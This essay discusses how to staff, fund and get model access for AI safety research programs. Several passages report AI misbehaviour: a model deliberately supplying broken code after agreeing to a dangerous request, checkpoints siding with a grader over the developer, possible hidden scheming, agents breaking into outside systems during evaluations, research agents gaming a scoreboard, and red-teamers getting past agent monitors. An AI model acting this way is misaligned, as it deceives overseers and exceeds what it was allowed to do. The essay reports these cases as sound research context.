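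Barish and Sanders did keep something useful from the failed Super Collider, a detailed management plan for their detector. Vogt asked Barish for a copy after LIGO's bad reviews. According to Barish, Vogt then lectured him on how awful it was without having read it. Sanders thought Vogt's underlying problem was that he couldn't bear the scrutiny that comes with hundreds of millions of dollars. Sanders saw the same trait in Samuel Ting, a Nobel laureate whose Super Collider detector had fallen through.

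Sanders and Barish, who rescued LIGO, both thought it would be easier to build than their detector for the Super Collider. So even they didn't claim that their methods would work for projects of every size, or when sponsors disagreed about whether they wanted the project.

### Work that a safety lead can hand over

LIGO's engineers could do a lot without asking a physicist because they could divide the sensitivity target among themselves. Ground vibrations, the heat in the mirrors and their suspensions, and the laser light itself all disturb the measurement. Independent disturbances combine as squares:

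total² = vibration² + heat² + light²

Suppose the total must not exceed 1. The project could allow 0.6 for vibration, 0.6 for heat and 0.5 for light, because the squares add to 0.97. An engineer who reduces the vibration to 0.55 knows she has met her target, whatever the laser group is doing.

Safety research rarely has a target that divides like this. A project leader can't assign each engineer a fixed share of a model's dishonesty to remove. But much of the supporting work does have stable interfaces. One example is the software that records a model's internal activity. To study these recordings, researchers often train a second, smaller model on billions of them, and they have to shuffle the recordings first so that the smaller model doesn't see long runs from the same text. Without knowing what the recordings mean, an engineer can test whether her program loses any, shuffles them properly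 and finishes overnight.

The same is true of sandboxes, transcript stores and software that schedules training runs. A program that mainly builds such things could have many engineers for each research lead and use most of the methods in the table.

Other work depends on the lead's judgment at every step. Suppose an engineer finds that a model behaves worse when a user mentions a deadline. The lead might suspect that the model is skipping steps, that the longer prompt itself hurts performance, or that the grader marks hurried answers too harshly. Each possibility calls for a different experiment, and the result determines the next one. If she planned six months of this work in advance, she would probably abandon the plan in the second week. Ten more engineers would let her run several experiments at once, but she would still have to decide which ones were worth running.

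The mistakes that take the most work to fix are likely to come from work that is harder to divide than it looks. As with LIGO's lasers and mirrors, a change by one group can create problems for another. Suppose one group runs models through coding tasks and another grades the transcripts. They agree to label each answer as a refusal or not. In month four, someone notices that a model sometimes agrees to help with a dangerous request and then deliberately supplies code that doesn't work. The graders now need a third label, and the program has to grade 40,000 old transcripts again and redo every comparison based on them.

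The program can prepare for this by following Barish's approach to the electronics. It should save complete transcripts instead of only the labels, and write the grading software so that one engineer can rerun it on all of them. Then, if the researchers change their definition of a refusal, regrading takes a few days of computing time and some careful reading, though the lead still has to check the new definition herself.

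### How many engineers one lead can direct

A manager can look after eight or ten people without understanding every detail of their work, but a research lead also has to judge what they find. Her time for this sets a rough limit on the size of her team:

engineers = H / (r × t)

A scientist who can spend H hours a week judging results can direct at most H/(rt) engineers, where r is the number of results each engineer produces a week that need her judgment and t is the hours she needs to judge each one. If she has 20 hours, and each engineer brings her one result a week that takes two hours to check, she can direct ten engineers. Directing thirty would take 60 hours a week.

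If 70% of the results have tests that other people can apply, the same lead has to judge only 0.3 results per engineer each week. She could then direct about 33 engineers, enough for a thirty-person FRO. These numbers are invented, and a real lead will lose time to hiring, funders and the occasional result that takes her two weeks to understand. But any team could measure its own figures in a month. AI agents that write code and run experiments would increase r, so she could direct fewer engineers unless the agents also helped her check results.

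She could also share the judging. When LIGO needed better lasers, Barish brought in expert groups from Hannover, Adelaide and Stanford, and they became the core of its laser group. Three deputies with good judgment would let a safety lead run a much larger team. But such people are scarce in a field this small, and some of them would rather lead their own research. The program would then need several research leads and would look less like a few scientists directing many engineers. That wouldn't necessarily make it worse, because Xu, Wu and Evans found that teams with a larger share of leaders produced more unusual ideas.

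A funder could find out which kind of program she is paying for by running it for three months with the lead and six engineers. Someone would record how long each result waited for the lead's judgment and how often the lead's answer changed what another engineer was doing. If results are piling up for the lead to review, hiring more engineers will lengthen the queue. If the lead is often idle while engineers repair the sandbox, the program probably needs more engineers.

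The lead shouldn't also have to run the schedule. LIGO had Barish to direct the project and Sanders to manage it, and a safety FRO could divide the work similarly between a research lead and a project manager. They would still disagree sometimes, for example when the lead wants to spend a month on a strange result and the manager has an environment due, so someone has to have the final say. When Sanders first visited LIGO, the engineers' main request was that he make a decision whenever they brought him something ready for one.

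## Whether outsiders can get the models they need

An outside safety program that wants to study frontier models depends on companies, which own nearly all of them and decide who can use them, for what purpose and for how long. LIGO and the public genome project had more control over what they needed. LIGO owned its lasers, so its managers could plan to change them. The sequencing centers bought their machines and chemicals, and human DNA was easy to get. When a private competitor began sequencing the genome, it couldn't stop the public laboratories from reading the same DNA.

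ATLAS physicists also depend on a machine they don't own, but CERN built the accelerator for physicists like them. An AI company builds models to sell, and a safety study could take up its engineers' time, reveal its methods or make its product look bad. Even a "CERN for AI" that trained its own models would need some data and models from AI companies, according to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*.

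### Six levels of access

| Level | What the researcher gets | A project it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | The model's answers to her questions | Compare refusals in short and long coding sessions |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to choose each possible next word | Estimate how often it would give a very rare dangerous answer |
| Fine-tuning | A copy that has had extra training on her examples | Plant a known flaw and see whether a test finds it |
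| Internal activations | Recordings of the signals inside the model as it answers, and sometimes a way to change them | Look for a signal that means "this is a test", weaken it, and see whether the model behaves worse |
| Weights | The model itself, to run, change or copy | Measure how little retraining it takes to remove a safeguard |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | What the model learned from, and copies saved during training | Find out when the model started cheating and what rewarded it |

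These levels aren't strictly cumulative. A researcher who downloads an open-weight model has the first five, but usually not the sixth. An evaluator working in a company's office may see training data without being able to copy the weights.

Prompting is enough for a lot of serious work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. But prompting is a slow way to find rare behavior. Suppose a model starts its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 tries. A researcher who can only send prompts needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If she can also see the model's output probabilities, she can read the 0.0001 probability of "Sure" after a single try, although companies that provide probabilities often include only the few most likely words.

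Companies sell fine-tuning for some of their models and keep the resulting weights. Some studies need more help from the company than that. For the anti-scheming experiment described earlier, OpenAI retrained its o3 model and the smaller o4-mini, according to its *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Its partner, Apollo Research, would have struggled to do this as an ordinary customer.

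Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can show how a behavior developed. In July 2026 Apollo published a study of checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3 by reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards the model for doing tasks well. The researchers fine-tuned these copies further, then tested whether they would side with the grader over the developer when the two conflicted. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that in one scenario, about breaking a promise, an earlier copy sided with the grader 40% of the time and a late copy 87%, an increase that testing only the late copy would have missed. Apollo also worries that a model could start scheming halfway through training and learn to hide it by the end.

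### What companies allow

Anyone can pay to prompt most released frontier models, but companies have always controlled access before release. A member of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, complained about this in a comment on an older forum post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risks before their release, but each company could decide whether to allow this unless the US government required it. Government institutes have had more success getting access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing testing by the American and British institutes, which have expertise in national security.

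In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised much more access, through embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Sam Altman called this a great idea and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same".

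Anthropic announced its first such team, from METR, in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of access in the same announcement. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only organization in it.

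OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed and differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Materials | Internal tools and systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to agreed questions about particular models |
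| Conversations | Staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize publicly | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it includes |

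UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it was unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Otherwise, readers could take a finding of no scheming to mean that Apollo had examined everything.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen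 these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the program doesn't meet the September pledge.

#### What limited access can achieve

Outsiders with much less access than employees have found real problems. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one person to do the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both visits had a narrow question and a clear test of success, which was whether an attack got past the monitor.

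Reading documents can also be useful. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. These materials let them check Anthropic's argument, but not test new ideas about the model.

An investigation's scope can also exclude the most interesting question. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen during training. OpenAI investigated that question itself and found that a training run had reinforced complex cheating, but no outsider could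 check its account.

These arrangements would not meet the needs of most directed programs. In each, a company chooses a few people to evaluate it for weeks or months. An FRO with thirty staff would want to build a tool over several years and give it to everyone. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is the closest to such a program. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes it as analyzing models during training to debug them and improve their alignment. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but the main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

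#### When a company stops the work

Access can also end suddenly for good reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests, and it halted external cyber evaluations. Evaluators sometimes weaken a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what it could do without them. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic had relied too much on a single barrier, a third-party test environment that was supposed to block unrestricted outside access. Anthropic later resumed the evaluations with new controls.

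Stopping was sensible, and a better contract would not have prevented it, but no evaluator could have planned for it. The thirty-person program described at the beginning spends about $190,000 a week. If a halt like this left half its staff idle for six weeks, the program would waste nearly $600,000 and might miss a milestone that other teams were waiting for.

### What governments can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

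This is the strongest legal tool so far for getting access when a company refuses, but its purpose is to check compliance and investigate serious risks. A researcher with a promising idea can't use it to get a company's checkpoints. She might become one of the Commission's experts, but the Commission's questions would then take priority over her own.

Audits are also becoming a legal requirement in parts of the United States. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants federal legislation to provide for embedded evaluators. Such a law would make it harder for companies to withdraw evaluators' access, but it would still need a separate provision for research that doesn't assess a particular company.

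### Why companies hold back

The companies' most serious reason for limiting outside access is the risk of theft. A company can't get a model's weights back once someone steals them, and every outside organization with access gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

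Companies also worry about trade secrets. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, as CNA reported, that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. For example, the way a company rewards its models might explain both why they perform well and why they cheat. Even a large collection of a model's written reasoning could help a competitor. Apollo proposes keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. It points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle other companies' secrets.

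Researchers have a weaker reply to worries about misuse. The July incidents happened during legitimate tests, so good intentions are not enough to make an unguarded model safe. Most safety projects can leave the safeguards on, but a program that needs an unguarded model should expect to work inside the company's secure environment or spend a lot on building an equally good one.

Providing access also takes time from company engineers, who have to prepare the data, explain their systems and check what leaves the company. Apollo describes alignment work during model development as already rushed. It argues that outsiders could study a training run in progress without delaying the model's release. But it doubts that companies will welcome such studies as help with debugging, because companies already pursue the failures that matter most to them. Apollo wants to carry out these assessments itself,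 so it has an interest in whether companies grant access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks these obstacles explain much of what happened to the September promises. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even a well-meaning company with no scandal to hide has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. This seems right, and it implies that companies will keep limiting access even if they trust the researchers.

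### Using models that anyone can download

Using open-weight models avoids most of these negotiations, and no company can take away a copy that a team has already downloaded. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, which is very little compared with a five-year program. A team using only open-weight models would soon be working on a model more capable than any that existed when it wrote its proposal.

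The four-month gap is in general capability, and a safety problem may not appear in open models after the same delay. Two models with equal scores can behave differently when their input suggests that nobody is monitoring them, because their developers trained them differently. The gap could also grow if the companies that release weights decide to stop. Most of these companies don't release training data or checkpoints. The nonprofit Ai2 publishes both for its OLMo models, which makes them very useful for studying how a behavior develops, but they are much less capable than frontier models.

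Downloading a model is free, but running it may not be. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A typical high-end chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need at least 13 of them just to load the model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, was designed for this problem. A researcher uses her own computer to write a short program listing the signals she wants to record or change inside a large open-weight model. The service runs the program on a copy of the model already in memory and sends her the results. Because many researchers share the same copy, each needs far less equipment.

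A researcher using a shared model service can't retrain the common copy without spoiling other people's experiments, so she needs her own copy for that. She also has to choose from the models the service offers and may have to wait her turn. The service can't host a frontier model unless the model's owner agrees.

### A locked box for tests

Evaluators usually test a private model by sending questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them and later train on them. Running the model themselves would avoid this, but companies almost never hand over the weights. In August 2026 Google and several partners tried another approach using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read.

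The evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from a safety test run by MLCommons, an industry group. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software. MINT Research explains how the method works:

1. Google submits the code that runs the model, and the evaluator submits the code that runs the test.
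2. Each side can hide trade secrets in its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that have no way to send data over the network.
3. Both sides approve the code and agree on who will receive the results.
4. The hardware produces a signed statement of what code the enclave is running, so each side can check that nobody has swapped it.
5. The encrypted questions and weights enter the enclave, and the model answers the questions there.
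6. The evaluator alone decrypts the answers and grades them.

AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a second test, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran with its own private questions.

The pilot fell short of the design in two ways. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the hardware's statement, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The encryption slowed the computation by less than 5%, according to the pilot's technical report, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

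Google DeepMind (2026) called Flash-Lite "frontier class", which is generous because it was the cheapest model in its family and fitted on one chip. The partners next want to use several connected machines, which they would need for a much larger model.

The enclave also gave AVERI only the first level of access, which let it send questions and read answers. In principle, the same method could let a researcher submit code that records internal activations and releases only a summary, while the weights and the raw recordings stay inside. That would suit a fixed test that hundreds of people want to run on every new model. It would work poorly for exploratory research, because a research lead who changes her experiment twice a day would need the company to approve new code each time.

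### Which projects need a frontier model

Most of the engineering work described so far can be done with open-weight models. A team can use them to build sandboxes, transcript stores and recording software, and to develop a detector for planted flaws. The experiment in which a weak model supervised a stronger one needed two models with a large difference in ability, which open-weight families can also provide. Mathematicians studying debate may not need a model at all.

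A team running the paired refusal test needs only a frontier model's answers. It should still ask the model's developer for permission first, because the developer could easily mistake several hundred dangerous requests for an attack.

Some questions can be answered only by studying a particular company's model, such as whether its newest model hides its reasoning, when in training this began, and whether the company's monitoring would detect it. Outsiders can study these questions only from inside the company or with materials it provides, so the questions suit a small embedded team better than an FRO.

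Some tools are harder to classify because a team can build them on open-weight models but wants companies to use them. A detector that works on every open-weight model may fail on a frontier model with a different design. The team could give companies a finished package to run on their own models, much as Apollo suggests that developers could run a fixed set of tests on their checkpoints. Companies would then be reporting their own results, but an outside evaluator could check a sample.

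A funder should find out whether the team can get access to the models it needs before paying for thirty engineers. If the deliverable requires a frontier model's weights or activations, the funder could require a signed agreement from at least one company by month six. Without an agreement, the team would either switch to a version of the deliverable that is worth building for open-weight models alone or stop.

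## Whether a plan of several years can keep up with AI progress

A funder of a five-year program has to guess what AI systems will be able to do by the end, even without the program. ARIA, the British research agency, guessed wrong on its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, because it expected models built outside the program to do much of the work.

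### What ARIA planned in 2024

The program's first director, David Dalrymple, thought that testing alone could never show that a powerful AI system was safe. Evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and users will try others. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let a system act only if somebody could prove that it was very unlikely to do harm. For a system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, this would work roughly as follows:

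1. Engineers use AI to help them write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about things like the weather.
2. They write a safety specification. In one of Dalrymple's examples, the chance that the system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. AI systems train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it meets the specification in every situation the model allows.
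4. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof. The engineers use the controller only if the proof passes.

The checker would reject a bad proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. People still have to trust the engineers' model of the grid, because the proof doesn't cover kinds of failure that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection.

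| Technical area in 2024 | Objection | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding: languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Continues under the name Tooling, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning: AI that helps write the models, finds proofs and trains controllers | AI with such proofs couldn't compete economically | Canceled before the main award |
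| Applications: working products in fields such as energy | Nobody would use it | Now focuses on cybersecurity |

He also had a much larger aim, which was for rival powers to agree to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers. He thought they might agree if AI used this way could deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years.

ARIA wanted a single British nonprofit to do all the machine-learning work, with excellent security because people could misuse its methods. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's call for proposals, offered £1 million to up to five small teams, which would spend three and a half months planning such an organization. One winner would then get £18 million if it raised at least another £3.6 million elsewhere, though ARIA kept the right to choose nobody. The call also asked applicants to predict how far their results would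 improve over two years, from both their own work and general progress in AI. This was the right question to ask. Within months, ARIA's own answer to it had made the award look pointless.

### The decision to stop

Dalrymple explained the decision in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought many of the capabilities the new organization was supposed to develop would arrive soon without it.

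Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized they could do that so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as power grids. The program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid AI progress had disproved one of the program's assumptions, that the most dangerous models might not become openly available. ARIA therefore wanted to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it saw the most urgent need.

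Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling. Her second reason for the new direction is that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by giving AI agents the tools to write software along with proofs that it is correct. DARPA had already shown that software with such proofs could withstand determined attacks, even on a manned helicopter, but the proofs took too much work for large systems.

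ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, it invites more teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they build. The program is still due to end in 2027.

### A failed plan or a working structure

There are good reasons to call this a failed plan. In a little over two years, the program lost its central organization and its route to a global agreement. The canceled organization was supposed to approve the toolmakers' requirements in 2026 and take over their code in 2027, and Ammann now lists the long-term upkeep of the tools among the questions she hasn't settled. The teams that won planning grants had spent months designing an institution that ARIA then decided not to fund.

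The other reading is that the structure worked. ARIA had promised at most £1 million in planning grants when it stopped, less than 6% of the main award. It could spend the rest on other parts of the program, a freedom DARPA's managers also have but an FRO with thirty machine-learning staff would have lacked.

I find the second reading more convincing as a judgment of the structure, but it doesn't show that the new plan is better than the old one. The evidence comes from the people who made the decision, and Dalrymple's main reason was a forecast. Ammann still considers it an open question how much AI agents can contribute, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. The program's purpose also changed, and someone who wanted to make superhuman AI safe to use might not have funded better-protected computer networks.

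The tooling probably survived because better AI makes it more useful. A proof checker works the same way whichever model finds the proof, and stronger models produce more proofs for it to check. The machine-learning organization would have been adapting general models to tasks that later general models might do without adaptation.

### Starting now or waiting

Even if nobody else will do a job, a program might finish it sooner by waiting for better tools. Suppose the job would take 36 months with today's tools, and tools double in speed every 12 months.

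If the program has to keep the tools it starts with, and it waits w months before starting, it will finish in month:

finish = w + 36 / 2^(w/12)

Each month of waiting makes the tools about 6% faster. At first this shortens the job by about two months, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the job would take only 17.3 months (12 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), another month of waiting shortens it by just one month, so the program should start. That happens after about 13 months of waiting, and the program finishes in month 30.

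If the program can upgrade its tools continuously, it works faster every month. By month T it has completed this much of the job, measured in months of work at today's speed:

work done = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1)

Setting this equal to 36 gives a finish at about month 19.

| | Start now | Wait 13 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools fixed at the start | Month 36 | Month 30 |
| Tools upgraded throughout | Month 19 | Month 25 |

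So a program that can upgrade will finish earliest if it starts now. Waiting would save money, though, because the team would work for about 12 months instead of 19. For the thirty-person program described at the beginning, waiting would save about $6 million but delay the finish by five or six months.

The calculation generously assumes that tools improve smoothly, that switching to better ones has no downside, and that every part of the job gets faster. Some programs can't upgrade freely. For example, if a dataset is useful only when every transcript comes from the same model, the team can't switch to a better model halfway through.

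It also assumes that the result is worth as much whenever it arrives, and ARIA's experience shows how wrong this can be. Suppose a general-purpose model can do the whole job in month 24. A team that starts now and finishes in month 19 will have spent about $16 million to get the result five months before the model could produce it. That could be worth the money if companies would otherwise release dangerous models during those five months, but a five-month lead would be a poor reason to build an ordinary test suite. A team that waited 13 months to start would finish too late to be useful.

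### When AI agents do the engineering

The case for FROs assumes that a research lead needs many engineers. Three studies from 2026 tested how much of the engineers' work AI agents can take over, and the results varied widely by task.

#### Fixing flaws that people can already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known problems, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

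As in the experiment where a weak model supervised a stronger one, a method's score was the share of a gap it closed, in this case the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method got zero overall if any benchmark did not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

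The agents improved on the original model for all ten problems, and their top-ranked methods also worked on an unseen benchmark. The gains carried over to larger models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one problem, and together they covered seven of the ten. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

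The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly due to luck. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model behind the agents. In a second comparison, which is harder to dismiss, both groups of agents could revise their methods, and those that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

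The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model for another chance at a higher score. The researchers excluded those attempts.

People still chose what to measure, which was the most important choice. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalize. The researchers chose problems that already had good public tests, and they don't claim that their results apply to problems without such tests.

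#### Answering an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a much less defined task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

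The agents did all the engineering, including setting up and repairing rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most of the experts surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking it. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures.

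Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better. Still, the contrast between the engineering and the science is striking, because the same agents did both with the same resources.

#### Reading what the agents write

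An organization that keeps its engineers and gives them AI tools still needs somebody to check the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

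The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer's monthly output rose from 21 pull requests to 44, though the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI use itself raised output by 46%. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

| Code review at the company | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
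| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to handle. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues point out that the share of undone changes would miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. In safety research, an error in a grading program could make a dangerous model look safe without ever causing a crash.

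*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has weaker evidence of the same trend in open-source AI research. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from contributors whom the study classifies as running fleets of agents, compared with about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. But even before such agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' changes, so the agents can't explain the whole difference.

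At the company, AI use raised output by 44% in newer code repositories and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. A new FRO would start with new code, so it might benefit more than an established laboratory.

### Whether judgment becomes the scarce input

These studies suggest that some kinds of scientific judgment, but not all, are becoming scarcer relative to engineering. The agents working on measurable flaws needed no help choosing a method, but they relied on people to decide which flaws mattered and which tests would reveal them. On the open questions, the agents lacked the judgment to recognize that an experiment was too weak to support a conclusion.

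Faster tools do little to speed up work that depends on a person's judgment. Suppose half of the 36-month job consists of judging results, which no tool speeds up, and this judging alternates with the rest of the work. Even with continuous upgrades, the job would finish at about month 27 instead of month 19, and no tool could bring it below 18 months. Judging also takes longer when there are more results. If a lead with 20 hours a week had spent two hours judging each of the agents' 1,601 methods, she would have needed about three years. Chen and colleagues avoided this because their benchmarks ranked the methods automatically.

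AI may eventually be able to make this judgment too. In the study of open questions, the automated reviewers flagged many of the flaws that human reviewers later criticized, though they mixed serious problems with trivial ones. They also never accepted the agents' final drafts, so it is unclear whether they would have recognized a good paper.

This creates a problem for FROs, because both they and AI agents work best when a deliverable has a clear acceptance test. The engineering that is easiest to justify to a funder may therefore be the first that no longer needs thirty people. The original argument for FROs still holds, because universities and companies will still have little reason to maintain a free tool for everyone else, but the organization that maintains it could be much smaller.

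A funder could respond by starting with eight or ten people and holding back the money for the rest. The agents in the alignment study cost about $4 an hour to run, or $35,000 for a year of continuous use. One employee's share of the thirty-person budget would pay for nine agents running all year, not counting the chips they need for experiments. The funder would first hire people who can design tests and judge results, along with a few engineers who can check the agents' code. If work piles up because the agents can't do it reliably, the funder can release money for more engineers.

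She should also keep comparing the team's tool with what anyone could get from a general model. Suppose that after six months the team's detector has gone from catching 60% of flawed models to 70%, while a new general model with a simple prompt has gone from 35% to 65%. General models will probably overtake the detector soon, so the team should consider dropping it and moving its engineers to building harder test cases. The team will need those to check whether the general model can be trusted with the job.

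## Whether results should be released at once

A research program that writes hard test cases for AI models has to decide who may see the cases. Publishing them lets every other team use them, but it also lets developers train on them. The leaders of the Human Genome Project faced an easier decision in 1996, when they agreed to give away DNA sequences almost as soon as their machines had read them.

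### The Bermuda Principles

David Haussler recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful biologists normally kept their data for as long as they could. A 1992 policy gave the Human Genome Project's American laboratories six months to release maps and sequences. In February 1996, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, brought about fifty scientists and officials to Bermuda, where John Sulston and Bob Waterston proposed releasing new sequence every day.

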